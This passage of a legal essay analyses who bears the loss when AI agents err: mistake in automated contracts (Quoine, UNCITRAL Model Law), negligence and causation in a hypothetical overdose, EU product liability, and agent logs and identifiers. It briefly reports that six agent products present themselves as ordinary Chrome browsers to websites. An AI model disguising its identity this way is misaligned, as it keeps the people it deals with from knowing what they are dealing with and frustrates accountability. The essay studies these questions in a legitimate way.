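Under Singapore law, one side's mistake about a fundamental term makes a contract void if the other side knew of the mistake. If the other side did not know but ought to have, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also acted unconscionably.

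Four of the five judges rejected Quoine's argument for two reasons. They held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would not fail, but had not been mistaken about the price as a term of the contract, because both programs had produced it as intended. They also held that B2C2 had not known of any mistake. Since B2C2's program had no knowledge of its own, they asked whether Boonen had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his fallback price, and whether he had acted to take advantage of this.

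The trial judge had found that he had not. Boonen had added the fallback mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and had lowered it twice before settling on 10. He thought trades at that price were unlikely but did not rule them out.

The majority counted any knowledge gained after the programming and before the contract was formed. Otherwise, a trader who noticed that the exchange was running out of orders could leave the program on to profit from the failure and still claim not to have known about it. Boonen's e-mail came too late to count. The majority added that his surprise suggested he had not planned for such a failure.

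Lord Mance, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have thought. Any such trader would have recognised a serious error, as Boonen did the next morning. Mance objected that the majority's test ignores the state of the market at the time of the trade, which is often what reveals a mistake. Under that test, a mistake counts only if the programmer foresaw the particular breakdown or believed that nobody could ever have a good reason to trade at the fallback price.

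The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade through programs without reserving a right to review each trade, so a court should not add that right afterwards. This argument is strong on an exchange, where one trade quickly leads to others. B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the Bitcoin on other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance answered this concern by treating the contracts as voidable, not void, so that a court could refuse to cancel them if that would harm an innocent third party. His approach suits the valve order well, because the pump firm objected the next morning and the supplier could probably still sell the valves to someone else.

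### When nobody chose the price

The majority limited their rule to deterministic programs, which they described as doing only what the programmer told them to do. The rule depends on this property, not on whether the program gives the same output every time. The judges could trace the price of 10 Bitcoin to Boonen because he had chosen that number and could explain why.

A trained network can be deterministic even though nobody chose its prices. If a program instead picks at random from three prices its programmer wrote down, a court could still ask the programmer about all three. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further, particularly for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

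If the supplier's agent runs on a learned model, its developer may not have known that the agent would accept an order at ten times its asking price. That ignorance helps the supplier under the majority's test, because the less a company understands its agent, the harder it is to prove that the company knew of a mistake.

Part of the rule still works for learned systems, because a court can examine what people found out while the system was running. If the supplier's staff notice in March that their agent makes unusually large profits from buyers who misread prices per box, and they leave it running, a court could treat them as knowing about similar mistakes in April. The Singapore Court of Appeal required a programmer to foresee only the type of mistake, not the exact one. It also treated deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge, so the supplier could not protect itself by switching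 off its alerts for suspicious orders.

The supplier could also use the majority's first reason to argue that the pump firm was not mistaken about a term and had only assumed, wrongly, that its purchasing agent would work properly. The firm could reply that both programs in *Quoine* worked as intended, whereas its agent recorded the wrong unit. The firm has the better argument, since the price per valve is a term of the order and a mistake about the unit excused the sellers in *Hartog*. But a court could reasonably disagree, because the firm itself never had any belief about this particular price.

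### The UNCITRAL Model Law

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The law covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems, whereas *Quoine* dealt only with deterministic ones. Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed what the system did.

Article 7 attributes the system's actions to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system to carry it out. The official Guide to Enactment lists factors that may help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The valve order is therefore attributed to the pump firm, even if the software vendor runs the agent on its own servers. The firm can still bring a claim against the vendor under other law.

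Under Article 7(3), the pump firm cannot avoid attribution solely because the result was unexpected. But even after attribution, whether the firm has to pay depends on ordinary contract law and, where a state has adopted it, on Article 8.

Article 8 is optional because some of those drafting the Model Law thought that existing law was sufficient and that a new rule might interfere with it. The article starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of its own system's output, then makes an exception. The other party cannot rely on an action if both of these conditions are met:

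- The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

The exception covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and surprising results from a system working as designed. It can defeat a claim that a contract exists or that it includes a particular term. The parties can agree to exclude the exception.

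The drafters also considered a general rule for determining a party's state of mind when a machine acts for it. One suggestion, similar to the approach in *Quoine*, was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. They left the rule out because national laws differ so much in how they treat intention and knowledge, and preferred to let judges decide which factors matter in each case.

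Article 8 does not allocate the burden of proof either. The Guide gives no separate reason, but the Model Law is meant to supplement national law, and the Guide leaves existing rules of evidence in place. The burden of proof could decide the valve dispute. In many legal systems, the pump firm would have to prove both conditions because it is invoking the exception. Evidence of what the supplier knew would mostly be in the supplier's records, and if those were missing, the firm could lose.

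Article 9 does not solve this problem, because it preserves any duty under other laws to disclose information about an automated system but creates no new duty. The drafters discussed operation logs and malfunction reports as examples of useful information, and acknowledged that the parties may not have access to them when an outside provider runs the system.

Article 10 prevents a party from using automation as an excuse for breaking the law or a binding contract. If the valve contract is valid, the pump firm cannot refuse to pay on the ground that a machine placed the order, and the supplier cannot excuse a late delivery by blaming its agent.

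### A supplier who notices the price

Suppose a sales manager at the supplier sees the order before the agent accepts it, realises that the buyer has confused boxes with single valves, and lets the sale go through. If the misread unit counts as a mistake about a term, the contract is void under the majority's approach in *Quoine*, because the supplier knew of the mistake before the contract was formed. Mance would also have released the buyer.

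Under Article 8, the supplier's knowledge meets the second condition, but the firm must still show that it could not reasonably have expected the order. The supplier could point out that AI agents are known to be unpredictable and that the firm's own tests found one bad purchase in a thousand negotiations. The firm would reply that it could not have expected this particular order.

The Guide partly supports the firm, because it calls for assessing the particular action and its circumstances at the time. It also reports a view from the drafting that an action is unexpected if the party would have refused the contract, or agreed only on fundamentally different terms, had it known of the action from the outset. The firm would certainly have refused to pay €120 per valve. If a known failure rate were enough to defeat the firm's argument, Article 8 would rarely help anyone who had tested their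 agent thoroughly. But a firm that had skipped testing should not do better, because the standard is what it could *reasonably* have expected, not what it actually expected.

If the manager doesn't see the order until the next morning, the majority in *Quoine* would ignore what the manager learns then, as they ignored Boonen's e-mail. Mance would treat it as confirmation that the mistake was obvious.

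### Nobody watching on either side

If everyone at both companies was asleep, as in the original example, a court following the majority's approach would ask what the people who built and ran the supplier's agent knew. If a programmer had written a rule to accept any offer at or above the asking price, the court could ask why there was no upper limit. The supplier might lose if the programmer left out the limit to profit from confused buyers, but would probably win if the programmer simply never thought of such an order. If the agent had learned to accept such orders without anyone noticing, the pump firm would probably have to pay €240,000.

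Mance's test favours the firm. A buyer who understood the supplier's quote would have no reason to offer ten times the quoted price, even during a shortage, when it might pay far more than usual. The mistake is arguably clearer than in *Quoine*, where B2C2's program had at least offered to sell at the price it received.

The result under Article 8 depends on what the supplier "could reasonably be expected to have known". The Guide explains this as what a reasonable person in the same situation would have known, but it does not settle whether that person has read the messages the agent received. If the person has read them, the quote and the order together make the mistake obvious; otherwise, the supplier had no way of knowing about it.

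| Situation at the supplier | Majority in *Quoine* | Lord Mance | Article 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager sees the mistake before the agent accepts | Firm probably not bound | Firm not bound | Supplier probably cannot rely on the order |
| Nobody is watching, and nobody foresaw such an order | Firm probably bound | Firm can have the contract set aside | Depends on whether the supplier is treated as having read its agent's messages |

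The better reading is that a company should answer for the messages it lets its agent receive and act on. Otherwise, it could gain an advantage over a company with human staff by ensuring that no person reads the messages. The majority in *Quoine* quoted a similar warning from the legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik that traders using algorithms must not become immune from the law of mistake.

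Under this reading, a supplier whose agent handles thousands of orders a night would sometimes lose a sale because of something no employee saw. But the supplier can add a check for orders far above its asking price, and it is better placed to do so than the buyer.

Neither test requires anyone to explain how the purchasing agent's model misread the quote. The saved messages and evidence of normal prices may be enough to show that the mistake was obvious. Test records would help show what the pump firm could have expected.

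### Enactment and draft contract terms

A model law has no legal force until a state enacts it. The UN General Assembly recommended this one to states in December 2024. The Commonwealth has since prepared its own model law, which states would also have to enact. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, it is intended to help member states adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including the one on automated contracting.

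In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) expect legislation to take time and propose terms that businesses can put into their contracts now. They are preparing the terms for the European Law Institute (ELI) in a joint project with UNCITRAL. The 28 May 2026 version is a working draft that the ELI has not approved.

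The draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome": an action outside the limits or purposes set in the contract, an action the parties could not reasonably have expected, or an action that departs from the limits or objectives the system's user set. For the valves, the first definition would be easy to apply if the contract set a price limit of €15. The third would be harder because the firm only told its agent to get the best available price.

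The parties then choose what happens after an unexpected outcome:

| Option | Effect on the party whose system acted |
|---|---|
| A | It is not bound |
| B | It must object promptly, and both parties then review the action and may agree to release it |
| C | It must promptly give notice that it rejects the action, but may choose to accept it instead |
| D | It is released only if it promptly gives notice that it rejects the action |

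Option B would not help the pump firm much because the supplier could refuse to release the firm. Under Option D, the firm's refusal to pay the next morning would probably be enough if the order met the chosen definition.

Options A, C and D go further than Article 8 because they can release a party even if the other side had no reason to suspect a mistake. Option C is also open to abuse. Suppose the purchasing agent orders 20,000 valves instead of 2,000, at €12 each. The firm could wait briefly, then keep the order if the market price rises and reject it if it does not. Requiring prompt notice limits this risk but does not remove it.

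Such terms bind only those who agree to them, and the pump firm had never dealt with the supplier before that night. On an open marketplace, the operator would have to include them in the rules that every user accepts. Publishing a warning elsewhere on the website is not enough, as Quoine discovered. Even well-drafted rules would not protect outsiders harmed by the agents' dealings, who would have to rely on the law of liability.

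## Who is liable for harm that nobody foresaw and nobody can trace?

People harmed by agents' dealings usually have no contract with the agents' owners, so they often have to sue in negligence. This branch of law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

Suppose a hospital's medication agent orders a painkiller from an outside pharmacy. The pharmacy has run out of the usual solution, so its agent sends one that is ten times as strong and mentions the change only in an attachment. The hospital's agent enters the usual strength in the patient's chart. The infusion pump maker's agent should block dangerous doses but lets this one through. The patient receives ten times the intended dose and suffers brain damage, resulting in losses of €900,000.

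The patient's lawyers must show that the companies should have foreseen this kind of harm, and that a particular company's carelessness caused it. Each company can reply that nobody could have predicted what its agent did, and that another company's agent caused the harm.

### The kind of harm and the way it happened

Many courts ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 British case, Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because it was foreseeable that a lamp could burn a child, even though the explosion was not.

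The answer depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. In *Doughty v Turner*, a cover slipped into a vat of molten liquid and reacted in the heat, and the liquid erupted over a worker. Burns from a splash were foreseeable, but the English Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, and the worker lost. The patient's lawyers will therefore describe the harm as an overdose, while the companies will describe it as the misreading of an unusual attachment in an exchange between two unrelated agents.

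Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that ordinary negligence law can deal with harm caused by AI agents. Anyone who deploys an agent knows that it will sometimes make mistakes, and the agent's task usually makes the possible harm obvious. A driving agent can crash, and a diagnostic agent can miss a tumour. A company can therefore be negligent in relying on an agent even if it does not know how the agent's model works.

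Herbosch limits this argument to systems built for specific tasks and accepts that it may fail for more general ones. Many current agents are general, so the limit matters more now than it did in 2025. But the incidents of 2026 made some harms easier to foresee, so a company that gives a capable agent unrestricted internet access can hardly claim that nobody imagined it acting against outsiders.

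Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, is less confident because some American courts consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty of care. In the United States, a claimant must establish this duty first. A judge decides whether it exists, while juries usually decide whether the defendant was careless and whether the injury was too remote. In New York and other states where judges examine the particular facts when deciding duty, a developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated the exact failure, and win before a jury hears the case. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the question of duty.

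Herbosch's and Abungu's accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Herbosch mostly assumes that a duty exists and both want courts to consider general categories of harm. Abungu proposes that judges deciding whether a duty exists treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it results from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). Juries would still decide whether the developer had been careful.

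Abungu justifies the proposal by arguing that developers choose unpredictability. They could build simpler models that people can read, but they prefer opaque ones that perform better, and in Abungu's view they should not escape liability because of that choice. Abungu overstates the alternatives, since no simple decision tree can negotiate with strangers in ordinary language. But developers do choose whether to release an agent that can, as Matthias conceded about his elevators, and that choice is enough to support the proposal.

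The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating raise a more serious objection to dropping foreseeability from the question of duty. They argue that liability for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to make anyone more careful, because nobody can guard against what they cannot foresee. Abungu replies that this liability could still encourage general precautions, such as more transparent models, and that foreseeability would remain part of the jury's decision.

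Foreseeing a harm does not by itself make a company negligent. American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, using a test named after the judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. If tenfold overdoses would otherwise injure one patient in 100,000, at a cost of €900,000 each, the expected harm is €9 per infusion. The hospital should pay €4 for a nurse's check that catches these errors, but not €30 for a laboratory test.

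Herbosch recommends this test for deciding when a company may rely on an agent. The test requires only a failure rate, not a prediction of which infusion will go wrong.

### Did carelessness make the difference?

A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. As Herbosch points out, even a well-trained agent makes some mistakes, so the claimant may be unable to prove that better training would have prevented the one that caused the harm.

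In American civil cases, it is enough to show that carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a carefully trained agent would misread a orders in every 10,000, and the hospital's carelessly trained agent misreads b. If carelessness only adds mistakes and prevents none, the probability that it caused a given mistake is

(b − a) / b

With a = 1 and b = 3, the probability that carelessness caused a given injury is two-thirds. Every victim can win full compensation, including the one-third who would have been injured anyway. With b = 2, carelessness has doubled the number of injuries, but the probability is exactly one-half, so every victim loses.

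In medical cases, some courts soften this all-or-nothing result by compensating patients for the "loss of a chance" of a better outcome. With b = 2, the patient could receive half of the €900,000. Herbosch thinks courts should extend the doctrine to medical agents, but notes that it rarely helps victims outside medicine. The patient's experts would also have to measure both failure rates, which takes many test runs when mistakes are this rare.

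### Three agents with three owners

With good logs, the number of agents may hardly matter to the patient. Suppose all three companies were careless. The pharmacy should have made its agent highlight the change, the hospital should have made its agent check the strength, and the machine's maker should have tested the dose limit. Any one of these precautions would have prevented the overdose, so each company's carelessness was a cause.

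Many legal systems then apply joint and several liability, which lets the patient claim the whole €900,000 from any of the companies. A company that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others. If the pharmacy is bankrupt, the other two bear the loss. The patient doesn't need to know which agent made the decisive mistake, a question that failure-attribution software often gets wrong.

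The usual test of causation fails when there are two mistakes and correcting either one alone would not have prevented the harm, as with the valve order that had both the wrong price and the wrong quantity. If the hospital's agent had also ordered ten times the volume, neither of its mistakes would count as a cause under that test. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed asking instead whether an act was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Both mistakes pass this test. Tenfold strength at a normal volume was enough to injure the patient, while normal strength at that volume would have been harmless. The same reasoning applies to the tenfold volume.

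Missing logs may also prevent the patient from proving which company caused the overdose. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that he had not fired the pellet. Neither could, so each was liable for the full harm. The patient could use this argument if all three companies were careless but only one of them caused the overdose.

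The same court shifted the burden to a single defendant in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A father and son had drowned in a motel pool with no lifeguard and no warning sign, and nobody saw how it happened. A lifeguard would also have been a witness, so the motel was responsible for the lack of evidence. Abungu cites both cases to show that American courts sometimes shift the burden onto defendants whose conduct made proof difficult. A company that failed to keep logs it should have kept is in much the same position as the motel.

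Courts find it harder to help a victim when only one of three companies was careless and nobody knows which, because making all three pay would be unfair to the other two. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), the California Supreme Court nevertheless required an entire medical team to explain how a patient's shoulder was injured during an appendix operation. But doctors and nurses work together and can find out what happened, whereas companies whose agents met once on a marketplace may know no more about each other than the victim does.

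If no company was careless, the patient cannot recover damages under negligence law. That could happen if each agent works safely with every system its owner could reasonably have tested, and fails only in this combination.

### The European Union's product liability rules

Product liability can help in such cases because the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), manufacturers must pay for certain kinds of harm from defective products, however careful they were. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 made this date one day earlier than the one in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

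Software counts as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer even if another company built it. So does a hospital that develops an agent for its own use. A hospital that only uses a purchased agent does not count as the manufacturer, so an injured patient would have to sue it under national law, usually for negligence.

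A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people may reasonably expect. Article 7 lists circumstances that courts must consider, and three of them bear directly on the overdose:

- the effect of any ability to keep learning after release
- the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products likely to be used with it, including through interconnection
- for a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so

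The infusion machine's maker therefore cannot ignore how its agent works with hospital software, and the failed dose check is strong evidence of a defect. But the second item still depends on what the maker could foresee. The maker of an infusion machine can easily foresee that it will work with hospital software, whereas an agent on an open marketplace may interact with software that did not exist when the agent's maker released it. Courts will also have to decide how many mistakes people should expect from an agent, since a single error does not prove a defect.

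A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That is much harder than proving that nobody could have predicted a particular mistake, because developers already know that language models sometimes misread attachments. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise after release from software updates it controls, or from a failure to supply necessary safety updates.

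Articles 9 and 10 deal with evidence. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary, while protecting trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but would find them excessively difficult to prove, for instance because of technical complexity. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

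The patient would therefore not have to explain how the dose-checking agent's model worked. But disclosure covers only evidence that the defendant has, so it would not give the patient a log that nobody kept or the records of a company outside the lawsuit.

Other provisions help when a manufacturer is hard to find. If the claimant cannot identify a responsible company in the European Union, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the claimant's request. The three-year limit for suing starts only when the claimant knows, or should know, whom to sue, although the right to compensation generally expires after ten years. If several companies are liable for the same damage, each can be held liable for all of it.

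The main limits concern who can claim and for what:

| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| The patient's brain damage and resulting loss of earnings | Yes |
| A medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| A fire in a private home | Yes |
| Deletion of a family's photographs | Yes |
| Damage to a machine used only for business | No |
| Deletion of a company's customer records | No |
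| The extra €216,000 that the pump firm owes for its valves | No |

The directive covers only damage suffered by individuals, so the pump firm could not use it to recover its own losses. An individual can recover money lost in a bad purchase only if the loss results from a kind of damage the directive covers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out this gap and cites JPMorgan, a bank that makes customers bear losses caused by an AI agent. Someone whose shopping agent overpays will mostly have to rely on contract and consumer law.

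### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. Businesses as well as individuals could have used the directive. It might have helped the patient sue the hospital, which the product rules do not cover if it only used the agent.

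The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, but incidents involving agents have revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. A week later, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were divided over bringing such rules back. One Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

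The comparison is fair on responsibility, but product liability already covers exploding chargers. New rules would matter more for harm caused by careless users of agents and for losses that product liability excludes.

### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, present a theorem about groups in which people and AI agents influence each other in a loop. If the agents are autonomous enough, the theorem holds that no division of responsibility among the individual members can satisfy four conditions:

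- Nobody has a share unless their action affected the probability of the outcome.
- Nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee that type of outcome.
- At least one share exceeds a chosen minimum.
- The shares add up to 100%.

In the theorem, an AI agent's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1: the probability that it acts in a way its human supervisor would not approve, and the degree to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest autonomy among the AI agents in such loops, and n the number of members in the smallest loop.

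The proof first argues that for certain outcomes produced by the loop, no member's foresight can exceed 1 − Λ. By the second condition, no share can exceed it either, so the n shares total at most n(1 − Λ). They cannot add up to 100% if this total is below 1, which happens when

Λ > 1 − 1/n

With three members and Λ = 0.7, each share is at most 30%, and 10% of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

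The theorem assumes that each AI agent's behaviour mixes what a human would want with what the agent chooses independently. It also assumes that members can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if they can affect it, and that feedback around the loop settles to one stable result, which excludes chaotic markets. The theorem also doesn't cover the valve purchase, because no person took part in the negotiation. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but acknowledge that this checks only whether the model is internally consistent, not whether it fits real systems.

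One step in the proof looks unsound. It derives the limit on foresight from how little the members know about an agent's reasoning. But if an outcome happens 95% of the time whatever the agent believes, anyone can predict it with 95% accuracy without knowing that reasoning. An intermediate formula in the appendix includes the outcome's overall probability, but the final limit omits it.

Even if the proof were repaired, the theorem would not bind a court, because the second condition conflicts with the law. The law requires harm to be foreseeable before someone is liable for it, but does not reduce the damages because the harm was unlikely. A driver who speeds past a school may have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting a child, but is liable for the whole injury if it happens, not for a thousandth of it. The four conditions could not all be satisfied even in this case, which involves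 no AI.

Joint and several liability also departs from the fourth condition. If three companies are each liable for the full €900,000, their shares add up to 300%, although the patient can collect only once. When the companies later divide the bill, their shares add up to 100%, but no rule caps a company's share at its ability to foresee the harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves describe joint and several liability as a precedent for the shared accountability they consider necessary for highly autonomous systems.

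Their result is more useful as a warning to legislators. Some American states have largely replaced joint and several liability with separate shares. If a state also limited each share to the harm that defendant could foresee, victims would bear the rest of the loss.

### Is there a responsibility gap in law?

The law has no general gap of the kind Matthias described, because it can make people pay for harm they neither predicted nor controlled. Some victims still go uncompensated. Many legal systems restrict claims for purely financial losses between strangers, whether or not AI is involved. Other victims cannot find out whose agent harmed them, or were harmed by a non-defective agent whose user was careful.

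Compensation also may not satisfy people who want to punish a wrongdoer. When a machine causes harm, people look for someone to blame, but there may be nobody who deserves it. The philosopher John Danaher has called this a "retribution gap." Making a company pay without proof of fault does not close that gap.

### Proposals for new rules

Full strict liability would make a developer pay for harm from its agent even if the agent was not defective. Herbosch favours this in principle, except where a user knowingly and freely took the risk, or where much of the benefit goes to society at large. Strict liability gives developers a reason to warn users, make their agents easier to supervise, and find precautions that a court would not have thought to require.

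The main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm without receiving all the benefits. Suppose autonomous cars kill five pedestrians where human drivers would have killed ten. The manufacturer pays for five deaths but earns nothing for the five lives it saved, so it may sell fewer cars than is good for society. Herbosch suggests spreading such costs more widely, for example through compulsory insurance. Strict liability would still require the victim to show whose agent caused the harm.

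A proposal called "operational agency" would have courts use an agent's observable features as evidence of fault. The agent's goals would stand in for human intention, its predictions for foresight and its safeguards for care. Courts would use this evidence to trace blame to the people who built, adapted and used the agent, without treating the agent itself as responsible. This would give judges evidence to examine when no person made the decision, and engineers can test some of these features by rerunning the agent under changed conditions.

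But an agent can appear to foresee harm without its owner foreseeing it. The infusion machine's agent might have calculated that a dose was dangerous without alerting anyone, and a court that treated this as the maker's knowledge would in effect be imposing strict liability. Evidence of what an agent knew may also be unstable, since in the 2026 tests, what Mythos 5 and other models appeared to know could depend on how researchers asked the question.

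Legal personhood would go further by letting victims sue the agent itself. Companies already own property, make contracts and pay damages without having minds, and in 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a similar status for the most sophisticated robots. An agent with a registered identity and its own funds could compensate a victim who did not know which person or company was behind it.

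The objection to making an agent itself liable is that it has only the money its owners give it. A company could assign its riskiest work to an agent with €1,000 in its account, and a patient owed €900,000 could collect only that €1,000. Lawmakers could require the agent to carry enough insurance, but they could just as well require the owner to register and insure it. The victim would then know whom to claim against and have a source of money, without any limit on the owner's liability.

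## What can be reviewed when a full explanation is unavailable?

A victim could use a register of agents' owners to find out whom to sue, but not to learn why the agent acted as it did. Courts and regulators have other substitutes for an explanation, each useful for a different task.

| Substitute | Task it mainly helps with | What it could add to the valve dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Replaying, explaining | Which messages the agent had read when it ordered |
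| Agent identifiers | Assigning | Which company was behind the supplier's account |
| Repeated runs | Predicting | How often the agent overpays |
| Advance limits | Predicting | The most the agent could have spent that night |
| Cancellation rules | None of the four | A way to undo the order without settling who was right |
| Review of the decision to deploy | Assigning | Whether the firm or its vendor was careless in using the agent |

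### Logging under the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires the provider, which supplies the system, to keep these logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for the deployer, which uses the system. Both duties apply only to logs the company controls, and data protection law can override the minimum.

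The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A recital in the amending law, published by the Council of the European Union, attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that did not yet exist. The pump firm's purchasing agent seems to belong to neither group, so the Act would not require anyone to log its negotiations.

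A company may lawfully delete its logs after six months, but a person injured by a defective product has three years to sue, so the log may be gone by the time a claim arrives. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out that providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years. But that documentation describes how the system works in general, not what it did on a particular occasion.

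Mahale also found that the Act sets no minimum content for logs, except for remote biometric identification. Article 12 requires logging of events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system as a whole. A company could log enough for those purposes and still be unable to tell which message or tool had led to a contested decision. Technical standards might fill the gap, but the Commission's request for them only refers back to Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that neither of the two logging standards was final.

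Mahale sees an awkward sixteen-month gap in this timetable. Since August 2026, providers have had to investigate the causes of serious incidents, and they must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation. But during the gap, no one is required to keep logs that an investigation could use. The gap may matter less than Mahale suggests, because a provider could argue, as with Article 86, that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027.

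Even in 2028, each company will log only its own side of a decision that several agents share, so no single log will capture the whole decision, as *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) notes.

### Private data and trade secrets in the logs

Companies have good reasons not to hand over logs. The pump firm's log would reveal its stock levels and bargaining habits, and a bank's log would contain its customers' financial information. Keeping such records for longer also increases the amount of data that could be stolen.

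A company can show the disputed parts only to an authority or court, as in CK's case. It can also prove that a log is unaltered without publishing it. The pump firm, for example, could deposit a digital fingerprint of its log with the marketplace every night. If it later produced the log in court, anyone could recompute the fingerprint and check whether it matched. A match would not prove that the log had been complete or truthful in the first place.

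Blacking out sensitive passages is riskier. Someone who removed the suppliers' attachments as confidential would also remove the words "box of ten".

### Records that only look like oversight

A harder objection is that companies will collect enormous logs nobody can interpret and then cite them as proof of control. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) explains how an intact log can lack the information needed to answer a legal question. Suppose a court asks whether anyone at the pump firm could have stopped the order. The log records that the agent placed it at 02:14 and had permission to do so. It doesn't show who had the authority to intervene, whether that person received an alert, or how many seconds they had to react.

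According to Janssen, a record can establish such a finding only if it classifies events in legal terms and shows how they relate, for example which permission covered which order. This is close to true by definition, since Janssen assumes a basic log that lacks this information. It is not yet known whether real logs lack it. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer legal questions from different kinds of records, but has not reported results.

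Detailed records can also mislead an expert. In an example from Mahale, an agent retrieves a fact, and a later step copies it correctly 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome depends equally on the fact and the copy. When the copy is reversed, any change to the fact changes the copy in the opposite direction, so the two effects cancel and the outcome stays the same. An investigator who changed the fact and reran that case with the same random draws would conclude that the fact had no influence. This happens in about one run in ten, and a log without the random draws would not show it.

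Storing logs is not oversight, but that is no reason for companies to keep less. The exchange that stored the trader Navinder Sarao's cancelled orders did not know they would matter, and prosecutors used them years later. A regulator could test a company's logs by asking the company to answer a few specific questions from them, such as who could have stopped the largest order on a given day.

### Tying an agent to a legal person

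An identifier helps assign responsibility only if it leads to someone a court can reach. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined public information about 30 agent products and found that seven published stable technical details by which a website could recognise them. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. OpenAI makes each signature with a secret key, and any website can check it against a published key. The signature proves that the request came from ChatGPT Agent but doesn't identify the customer who gave the instruction.

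In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues make the same complaint about current protocols in general, which can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that links every agent to a legal person, with software that checks the agent's legal authority before each act and can revoke that authority. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a national registry of corporations through which AI agents would act. The registry would hold each corporation's public keys, so that a supplier could verify a buyer's agent in milliseconds.

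Neither scheme is in use, and Blycha and colleagues list testing and a basis in legislation as open questions. Standards bodies are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST asked in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* what information an agent's identity should contain and whether to tie it to an organisation. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes engineers still debating the matter at a recent internet standards meeting in San Francisco. Products for controlling agents inside one company are further along. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that Nvidia launched one in September.

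Flanagan also asks how identifying agents would affect the privacy of the people behind them. If a shopper's agent showed the same identifier to a pharmacy, a bookshop and a divorce lawyer, the three could combine what they knew about the shopper. A register could issue a different identifier for each website and reveal the owner only to a court. This would protect privacy but make it slower to trace the owner when something goes wrong.

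A valid identifier may still lead to a company with no money, or to an honest firm whose key was stolen. A marketplace that also admits unregistered agents gains little from registration, because anyone planning fraud will stay unregistered.

### Agents that ask each other for reasons

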